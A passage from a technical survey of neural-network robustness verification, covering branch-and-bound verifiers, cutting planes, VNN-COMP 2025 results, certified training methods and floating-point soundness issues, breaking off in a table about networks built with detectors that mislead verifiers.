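Its minimum over the whole box is −0.05, at p₁ = 1 and p₃ = p₄ = 0.4. But z₃ is −0.2 at that point, so it lies in the other half. Subtracting β(p₃ + p₄ − 1) gives

−p₁ + (2 − β)p₃ + (1 − β)p₄ + β − 0.25.

For β between 0 and 1, the minimum of this expression is −0.05 + 0.2β, which reaches the true minimum, 0.15, at β = 1. For the half with z₃ ≤ 0, the verifier would add βz₃ instead, but the bound there is already 0.15 with β = 0.

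In a deep network, the verifier adjusts the coefficient of z by β when the substitution reaches that neuron, and then continues towards the pixels. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can optimize the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. With the best values of both, the bound equals the optimum of the triangle program with the split constraints and the same pre-activation bounds. Gradient ascent may not reach this optimum, so a complete verifier can use a linear-programming solver for subproblems in which every ReLU is fixed and the bound is still not positive.

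Each split adds only one number, and a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. *Beta-CROWN* reports running times up to three orders of magnitude shorter than those of branch and bound with linear programs, and fewer timeouts than any other method at the time. When the search was stopped early, the method also certified more images than semidefinite relaxation, in about a thousandth of the time. The *β-CROWN* code repository describes its bounds as similar to or better than those of SDP-FO, a fast approximate semidefinite solver. These results are possible despite the single-neuron limit on relaxations because splitting changes the problem that the verifier relaxes.

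### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality added to the relaxation to exclude some points that the network cannot produce, without excluding any that it can. In the two-layer example, adding the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 raised the triangle program's bound from −4.5 to −4.

GCP-CROWN, introduced in 2022, lets back-substitution use cuts by giving each one its own multiplier. Back-substitution in the example reaches

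y ≥ −1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1.

Since h₁ + h₂ − 2 is never positive, adding half of it keeps the bound valid and gives

y ≥ −h₁ − 2.

The upper line for h₁ is 0.5(v₁ + v₂) + 1, so y is at least −0.5v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 3. The minimum of this bound over the input box is −4, which is the exact answer and requires no splits. Cuts can also involve the binary variables of the integer program, so the verifier can relate the states of different ReLUs.

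The difficulty is finding useful cuts in large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduced BICCOS, which derives them from subproblems that the search has already proved. Let aₖ be 1 when ReLU k is active. Suppose the verifier proves the subproblem with a₁ = 1, a₅ = 0 and a₇ = 1, and then finds that the last two choices alone are enough for the proof. No counterexample can have a₅ = 0 and a₇ = 1, so every counterexample satisfies

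a₇ ≤ a₅.

This inequality also applies to the subproblems with a₁ = 0, which the search has not reached yet. Dropping the unnecessary choice is essential, because a rule containing all three choices would exclude only the subproblem already proved. NeuralSAT learns similar rules, but BICCOS adds them to the relaxation as linear constraints.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues also run several search trees to discover more cuts. They report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts during a search and lets the verifier settle more instances, including on networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. Such cuts hold only for possible counterexamples, so they are sound for deciding whether a margin can be zero or negative, but not for computing the network's full output range.

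### Clipping the input box

In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to shrink subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) calls this domain clipping. Every back-substitution produces a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the pixels. Where this bound is positive, the margin is too, so any counterexample must lie where the bound is zero or negative. The verifier can discard the rest of the box and compute new bounds on what remains.

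Suppose the constant in the four-pixel margin were 0.67 instead of 0.75. The true minimum would be 0.07, but back-substitution would give −0.03. Its linear bound would be

m ≥ −p₁ + 0.5p₃ − 0.5p₄ + 1.07.

The right-hand side can be zero or negative only if p₁ is at least 0.97, p₃ is at most 0.46 and p₄ is at least 0.54. In this smaller box, z₃ lies between −0.06 and 0.06, so the relaxation is much tighter. A second back-substitution gives a bound of 0.04, which proves robustness without splitting.

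Once the verifier has expressed split constraints in terms of the pixels, it can use them for clipping in the same way. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the team claims that clipping cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. Those controllers have few inputs, though. In an image with thousands of free pixels, one linear inequality may hardly narrow any single pixel's range, but it can still tighten the bounds on hidden neurons.

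### Relaxations that nearly match the exact answer

Another option is to use a relaxation so tight that little or no splitting is necessary. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, starts from a completely positive program, which has no relaxation gap but is NP-hard to solve. The tractable relaxation of this program that takes the least computation is the doubly non-negative program, a semidefinite relaxation that also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative.

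Standard interior-point solvers cannot handle this program at practical sizes. Rosen writes the large matrix as the product of a much thinner matrix and its transpose, and optimises the thin one. This saves memory but makes the problem non-convex, so the optimiser can stop at a point that is not the minimum. The value there could be too high to use as a lower bound on the margin.

A separate procedure therefore searches for multipliers that prove the point is globally optimal. Rosen reports bounds consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method, often equal to the exact answer. Even an exact bound does not prove robustness without a valid certificate.

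### The 2025 competition

The annual competition is the broadest comparison of verifiers. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues ran the remaining seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended problem sets, using cloud machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 processor cores without a graphics card, 32 cores with an A10G card, or 8 cores with a V100 card. Whoever proposed a problem set chose its time limits, up to a total of six hours.

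Each set counted equally, and the best tool on each set received 100 points. The organisers gave no bonus for speed. Teams tuned their tools' settings before the final test sets became public, except for NeuralSAT, which needs no tuning.

The table shows the overall ranking on the regular sets and the results on three image benchmarks. The first number in each pair is the number of properties the tool claimed to prove, and the second is the number of counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not take part.

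| Tool | Overall score | CIFAR-100 (200 problems) | Tiny ImageNet (200) | VGGNet16 (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 100 + 29 | 137 + 38 | 17 + 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 87 + 25 | 116 + 37 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 61 + 25 | 68 + 35 | 13 + 1 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 0 + 10 | 0 + 5 | – |
| NNV | 796.4 | 190 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | – | – | 14 + 1 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | – | – | – |

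NNV's lead on CIFAR-100 is not credible. It claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, a total of 219 answers for 200 problems, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. The organisers initially penalised neither tool. They then recomputed the scores with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, because rounding differs between machines. With this tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong, its score on this benchmark fell to zero, and nnenum overtook it in the overall ranking. NNV includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these results. NeuralSAT also received four penalties on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny ImageNet in both the original and recomputed scores.

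SobolBox evaluates the network on well-spread sample points and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers counted 55 wrong results or missing counterexamples with zero tolerance, and 437 with the small tolerance.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to which tool will solve a particular problem. nnenum finished sixth on the regular sets but solved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 problems without a graphics card. A comparison on 79 networks also found no single best verifier, because the top tools complemented one another. In the fully connected category of the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well, but each solved many problems that the other did not. Running several sound verifiers can therefore settle more images than spending the whole time budget on one.

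α,β-CROWN's lead on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks may partly reflect its team's familiarity with the networks, since the team proposed those benchmarks. But it solved the most problems overall, 2,575 of the 2,699 in the regular sets. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

The seventh VNN-COMP was scheduled for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon. Wooding (2026) wrote in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the organisers would finalise and present the results there. The 2025 report appears to be the latest detailed account of the competition's results.

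### What search adds to a one-pass bound

The two ResNet benchmarks measure the gain over one-pass CROWN directly, because their designers removed every image that CROWN could prove robust. With up to 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of 200 CIFAR-100 images and 137 of 200 Tiny ImageNet images robust. Part of this gain comes from optimised slopes and cuts rather than from splitting. The designers also used CROWN bounds in training, which should make these networks easier to certify than ordinary ones.

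A similar test on small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also excluded most images for which an attack could find an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 125 of the 200 remaining problems. A minute or two of search per image can therefore prove robustness for a large share of the images that neither an attack nor a one-pass method can settle.

In the same benchmarks, search starts to fail on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which account for 71 and 25 of the 124 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided in the regular sets. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. By contrast, six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems on a set of smaller convolutional networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

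The number of parameters does not determine the limit, though. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN still settled all 18 problems on it. Some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. A small enough perturbation leaves most ReLUs stable even in a very large network.

The Relusplitter benchmark contains both original networks and versions rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of its problems, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. All three had solved at least 99% of the ACAS Xu problems, one of the benchmark's sources. The other sources were harder even before rewriting, so rewriting may not explain the whole drop.

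Faster hardware only slightly increases the number of ReLUs a verifier can split exhaustively. A verifier that bounds 10,000 subproblems per second can bound a million in 100 seconds, enough to cover every combination of states of about 19 ReLUs. A machine ten times as fast would add only three or four more. If a network has thousands of unstable ReLUs, search succeeds only when a small number of them account for most of the error, or when cuts and tighter bounds remove large parts of the tree. More search time is unlikely to certify an image when the one-pass bound is far below zero because many neurons each contribute a little error.

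## Training a network that loose bounds can certify

Even the best verifiers can rarely certify a convolutional network at a useful radius if it was trained only for accuracy. Such a network has too many unstable ReLUs for branch and bound to split, and the bounds are far too loose without splitting. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst images an attack can find, makes a network harder to attack but not much easier to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Its accuracy under attack was 73.26%, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

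Certified training makes a network easier to verify. At each step it computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. De Palma used a method of this kind to train a network of the same design and certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. Clean accuracy fell from 88.23% to 81.55%.

### The interval loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), where m_j is the margin over rival class j. The loss falls when any margin rises, so replacing every margin with a lower bound that holds over the whole box gives an upper bound on the loss for every image in the box.

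Gowal and colleagues take these lower bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) and mix the resulting loss with the ordinary one:

L = κ · log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)) + (1 − κ) · log(1 + Σ exp(−g_j)).

Here m_j is the margin at the original image, g_j is its interval lower bound over the box, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Interval bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so standard software can compute their gradients.

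The four-pixel example has only one rival class. Its margin of 0.35 gives a clean loss of 0.533, and the interval bound of −0.25 gives a worst-case loss of 0.826. With κ = 0.5, the combined loss is 0.680. The true minimum margin, 0.15, would give a worst-case loss of 0.621, so the loose intervals add about 0.2 to the worst-case term.

### How the loss changes the weights

Suppose training adjusts only the bias of the convolution, which is −1. Lowering it to −1.2 changes the pre-activation bounds to

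- z₁ in [0.3, 0.7]
- z₂ in [−0.1, 0.3]
- z₃ in [−0.4, 0]

The interval bound on the margin becomes −0.7 + 0 − 0 + 0.75 = 0.05, so intervals now certify the image. The margin at the original image is still 0.35 and its true minimum over the box is still 0.15, so the network is no more robust at this image than before, only easier to verify. The clean loss does not favor this change, since it stays the same as the bias falls from −1 to −1.2, while the interval loss falls steadily.

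Lowering the bias further, to −2, makes all three ReLUs inactive for every valid image, so the margin is always 0.75. Intervals then give the exact margin, but the network assigns the same label to every image. In real training, the loss on images from other classes counteracts such a change.

In larger networks, the interval loss also penalises paths of opposite sign, because they widen the intervals even where their true effects cancel. Training shrinks these paths, and those that remain mostly have the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* attributes the much tighter bounds of interval-trained networks to this effect.

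Early results from Gowal and colleagues show how well networks adapt to the bound. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone certified 91.79% of the test images, and integer programming raised this only to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where integer programming raised certified accuracy from 44.12% to 50.02%.

This adaptation also restricts what the network can compute. Many useful image features, such as edges, are differences between nearby values, and the interval loss penalises computing such differences. If the restriction is stronger than certification requires, the network fits the images less well than it could, which researchers call over-regularisation.

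### Failures early in training

Interval bounds are loosest before training starts. If the lower bound on a margin is −1,000, the interval loss is about 1,000, and its gradient overwhelms that of the clean loss. The quickest way to reduce the interval loss is to shrink the weights or switch ReLUs off, because an inactive ReLU outputs an interval of width zero. A ReLU that is inactive for every training image receives no gradient and rarely recovers. If too many ReLUs become permanently inactive, the network moves towards giving every image the same scores.

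Gowal and colleagues avoid this by starting training at ε = 0, where the interval loss equals the clean loss, and slowly raising ε to its target. They also gradually lower κ from 1 to 0.5. In their tests, raising ε gradually was necessary. The training radius can also be larger than the certification radius. For example, they trained at 0.2 to certify MNIST images at 0.1.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, by Shi and colleagues, addresses the same problems more directly. Its initialisation keeps interval widths from growing from layer to layer. During the warm-up, when ε is rising, an extra penalty discourages an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. The method also adds batch normalisation before every ReLU. These changes gave lower verified error with much shorter training.

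*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under equal conditions, uses these techniques throughout. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its training still raises ε over 120 of the 240 passes through the data. The paper also reports that some earlier implementations of batch normalisation wrongly changed the statistics in the middle of a training step, so the clean loss and the attack applied to slightly different networks.

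The number of inactive ReLUs is a poor measure of whether training has failed, because inactive ReLUs are not always harmful. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two newer methods switched off more neurons than plain interval training and still achieved higher clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the same two methods kept more neurons active than plain interval training.

CROWN-IBP stabilises training with a tighter bound, which it computes using intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitution for the margins. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that interval training with κ = 0 did not converge reliably on all models when ε rose quickly, and that CROWN-IBP performed better for every schedule of κ they tried. A later version bounds the total loss directly instead of each margin, which makes it practical for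 datasets with hundreds of classes. It takes about four times as long per step as ordinary training.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained with interval bounds have usually reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained with zonotopes or full linear relaxations, even though intervals bound the true worst case more loosely.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. CROWN's bound can jump because its rule for the lower line switches between slopes of 0 and 1. In the paper's tests on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations.

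The variant of the four-pixel example in which r₃ has a plus sign contains such a jump. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation bounds of z₃ are −0.2 and 0.2, and CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1, which gives a margin bound of −0.05. With a bias of −1.001, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the margin bound jumps to 0.15. Gradient descent does not find this improvement because, with the slope at 1, the margin bound rises as the bias rises, so the gradient points away from the better value. The interval bound does not jump at this bias.

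DeepZ's bounds are continuous, but Jovanović and colleagues found that, from very early in training, they are highly sensitive to changes in the weights. The slope of its parallelogram, u/(u − l), depends on all the earlier layers, so one weight can affect the final bound in many ways. Interval bounds respond more simply, which makes them easier to minimise even though they are further from the true worst case.

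If this explanation is right, tighter relaxations should train networks well once the optimisation problem is solved. Balauca and colleagues have tried to solve it by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise. Mao, Balauca and Vechev still judged intervals to be the most effective basis for training.

The effect of tightness also seems to depend on the radius. Gowal and colleagues found that Wong and colleagues' tighter method beat intervals on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but not at 8/255. In the later benchmark, CROWN-IBP certified more images than plain IBP at 2/255 and fewer at 8/255.

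The best networks do not always have the tightest intervals. Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured tightness, the true radius divided by the interval radius, for networks trained in several ways. At small ε, certified accuracy rose as tightness fell, and the best networks had tightness close to zero. At large ε, tightness was much higher and its relation to certified accuracy was unclear. Training has to make a network verifiable, but at small ε interval training restricts the weights more than is necessary for a strong verifier to certify the network.

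### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Newer methods deliberately weaken the interval loss, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This is acceptable because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues, bounds only a small part of the box. It first runs an attack to find a bad image, then places a smaller box of radius λε around it, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the original one. It computes the interval loss on this smaller box. In the four-pixel example, an attack can find the image (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5), where the margin is 0.15. With λ = 0.4, the smaller box has its centre at (0.96, 0.8, 0.44, 0.5) and a radius of 0.04. The interval bound over it is

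−0.84 + 0.16 − 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.05,

compared with −0.25 for the full box and a true minimum of 0.15.

TAPS splits the network in two instead of shrinking the box. It propagates intervals through the early layers, then runs an attack within the resulting box to find values that give the later layers a high loss. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, so training is slow when there are many. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training took about 78 hours, compared with 19 for IBP and 42 for MTL-IBP. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's smaller box.

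MTL-IBP simply averages an attack loss and an interval loss:

L = (1 − τ) · L_attack + τ · L_interval.

In the example, the attack loss is 0.621 and the interval loss is 0.826, so τ = 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.724. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. The margins 0.15 and −0.25 average to −0.05, which gives a loss of 0.718.

The best mixture depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Mao, Balauca and Vechev chose τ = 0.01 at 2/255 and τ = 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, they chose λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 at the same radii. At 2/255, a very small share of the interval loss is enough to turn a network that verifiers can hardly certify into one with a certified accuracy above 60%.

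The paper that introduced MTL-IBP calls a loss expressive if changing one parameter can move it continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the interval loss, and argues that this property is crucial. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all have it.

Melis and colleagues question whether the formal property is necessary. Their method, AD-CERT, uses distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network, here an adversarially trained one. AD-CERT replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a penalty for differences between the student's class probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the original image. This penalty is not a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT lacks the property, yet it reached higher certified accuracy than the expressive losses.

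This may be because the teacher sets a finite target for each margin. If it gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 5%, the penalty is smallest when the student's margin between them is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it always rewards larger scores. Melis and colleagues suggest that finite targets make the loss smoother.

De Palma's CC-Dist also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but it compares the values in the last hidden layer instead of class probabilities and includes interval bounds in the comparison.

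### Verifying the finished network

Networks trained with the newer losses need a stronger verifier than the intervals used in training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev checked the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three methods, the strongest of which was MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that can relax several neurons together.

| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
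|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network does poorly when verified with interval bounds alone, but branch and bound succeeds because few of its ReLUs are unstable. Random sampling showed that at least 1.53% are unstable on average, and interval bounds showed that at most 3.42% are. Certifying the test set still took about 75 hours, compared with about 10 for training the network. Verification also left 3.28% of the images undecided, compared with 0.11% for the IBP network.

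### Clean and certified accuracy

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The main results come from Mao, Balauca and Vechev, who used MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues verified AD-CERT with α,β-CROWN, allowing 400 seconds for branch and bound and 1,000 seconds in total. De Palma verified CC-Dist with OVAL, another branch-and-bound tool, allowing 600 seconds. Its figures are averages over six training runs. These networks all use the same seven-layer convolutional design. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 results are for different networks, which they verified using integer programming with a limit of 10 minutes.

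| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP, 2018 | 98.94 / 97.77 | – / 91.95 | – / 50.02 | – / 32.04 | – |
| IBP, retrained | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
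| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
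| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The zeros for adversarial training mean only that MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images. De Palma certified 17.4% of 500 Tiny ImageNet images for an adversarially trained network, and a verifier with that success rate would certify none of ten random images about one time in seven.

The newer losses help most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on retrained IBP by about 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in clean accuracy. At 8/255 it gains about 6 points in clean accuracy but almost nothing in certified accuracy. Over three training runs at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP, 34.97% for SABR and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, and these differences are within the variation between runs. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT leads TAPS by one image in 10,000.

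Some of the gains reported in the original papers also came from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. Better tuning and corrected batch normalisation raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they reduced MTL-IBP's lead over IBP from 0.52 to 0.10 percentage points.

Differences between verifiers probably matter less. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (0.15%) at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Nobody has reported the same check for α,β-CROWN on these networks, but AD-CERT's lead of 0.67 points over MTL-IBP at 2/255 is several times larger than the disagreement between MN-BaB and OVAL.

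The ranking of the two distillation methods is less certain. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist, it reached a certified accuracy of 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while AD-CERT reached 65.20% in the same setup. De Palma reported an average of 64.43% for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues identify the teacher as the main remaining difference between the two setups and acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT in both sets of results.

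SortNet, which limits its Lipschitz constant to 1 by design, does better than the best ReLU networks at the largest CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255. Melis and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% for it at that radius. SortNet falls well behind the best ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

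### The loss of clean accuracy

On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT lowers it by 12 points at 2/255 and 38 points at 8/255. At 8/255, the certified classifier mislabels nearly half of the unaltered test images.

Most of this loss comes from making the network verifiable, not from making it resist attacks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 78.71% clean accuracy and 35.93% accuracy under attack. MTL-IBP's network had almost the same accuracy under attack, 36.02%, but only 54.28% clean accuracy. Both attack figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The figure for the adversarially trained network is probably the less reliable estimate, since no verifier has certified an accuracy close to it.

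The user can partly control the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy by adjusting τ or λ. As either falls, clean accuracy rises. Certified accuracy also rises at first, because the network fits the data better, but it drops sharply once the network becomes too hard to verify. Most published results use the setting with the highest certified accuracy, so they don't show the best choice for someone who values clean accuracy more.

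Larger networks have helped only modestly. With IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, moving from a five-layer to a seven-layer network reduced the number of uncertified images from 771 to 620. The two networks shared 526 of these failures, but would have shared only about 48 if their failures were independent. Different training methods also fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MN-BaB could not certify 5,206 of the 10,000 test images for any of the networks trained with six different methods. Some images seem to be hard for this whole family of methods.

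Extra depth also makes intervals looser, so *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* recommends making networks wider instead. De Palma expects larger teachers to help, but has tested only teachers with the same design as the student.

Results on ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, suggest that network size alone is not enough for high accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units for ε = 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training, and interval bounds certified 6.13% of the images. In 2026 De Palma's seven-layer network reached a clean accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12%. Both the training loss and the verifier had improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

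There is less evidence on additional data. De Palma cites work by Altstidl and colleagues in which artificially generated images improved networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certificates for those networks do not depend on interval bounds, so the result does not show that more data would help ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. More images could reduce overfitting, but interval training would still restrict the weights.

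## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed network

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical function that the deployed network computes only approximately. The certificate may not hold for the deployed network because of rounding, a bug in the verifier, or a difference between the network that was verified and the one in use.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10⁸, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. The order of addition therefore matters:

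(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Computing a neuron's output may involve adding hundreds of products, in an order set by the software. Graphics processors divide these sums among many threads, so the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together.

Suppose someone adds 10⁸ to r₂ in the four-pixel network and subtracts it again in the last layer. In real arithmetic the margin stays the same, with a minimum of 0.15. In float32, r₂ + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, because r₂ is at most 0.5. If the last layer subtracts 10⁸ before adding the other terms, r₂ disappears and the margin becomes −r₁ − r₃ + 0.75. This is 0.05 at the original image but −0.05 when p₁ rises to 1.0. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would certify the image, but the certificate would be false for the float32 program.

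### Outward rounding and its cost

The verifier's calculations also involve rounding. Interval arithmetic can allow for this by outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up to a number the format can store. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, the addition gives [10⁸, 10⁸ + 8] and the subtraction gives [0, 8]. This interval contains both the true answer, 1, and the float32 answer, 0.

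Outward rounding usually widens the bounds only slightly at each step, but the extra width accumulates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the effect for GPUPoly on fully connected networks. In 64-bit arithmetic, outward rounding removed no certificates. With GPUPoly's float32 analysis, certified accuracy fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST and from 41.26% to 0.02% on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly adds an error term for every product, and these terms grow with the width and depth of the network.

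Murray's method loses fewer certificates. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the allowed region. On the same CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, and using measurements from a 64-bit run raised it to 27.52%. On MNIST, the loss was at most 0.23 percentage points. The method certifies ℓ2 distances, and the experiments did not include convolutional networks.

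DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly account for rounding, and PyRAT uses rounded intervals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for calculations on CPUs. PyRAT ran in the competition on a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all its results. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. α,β-CROWN supports 64-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors smaller but does not bound them.

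### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can produce false certificates. They searched for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network, and they constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger, and a complete verifier still reported them robust. Their attack exploits numerical errors in the verifier's integer-programming solver, so it does not affect verifiers that rely only on sound bound propagation.

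In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that even a verifier with no numerical errors of its own may analyse the wrong network. They distinguish the theoretical network, which uses real numbers, from the deployed network, which has a particular number format, order of operations and hardware. If the order of operations can vary between runs, one input has several possible outputs, and a sound verifier must cover them all.

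Outward rounding alone does not ensure this. If the verifier evaluates (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. A deployed network that adds in the other order returns 0, which lies outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove several general results about IBP with outward rounding:

- The interval always contains the real-arithmetic result. It also contains the deployed result if the verifier uses the same fixed order, number format and rounding rules as the deployed network.
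- If the deployed network may use any order, there are sums for which a verifier's chosen order gives an interval that misses a possible output.
- Adding the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always produce the lowest possible output, so neither order solves the problem.

Finding the summation order with the lowest output is suspected to be NP-hard. The results also apply to symbolic methods, and a tighter ReLU relaxation doesn't help, because the proofs need only sums of constants. For such sums, CROWN and DeepPoly do the same calculation as IBP, while DeepZ gives slightly wider intervals that can still miss an output.

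The experiments used an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, plus extra neurons that detect the number format or the order of addition. Each detector contains a large number ω, chosen so that ω + 1 rounds to ω. When a detector detects its target environment, the network changes its predictions, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

They tested eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them.

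| Detector | What it adds up | Triggered in the tests? | Verifiers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | yes | all |
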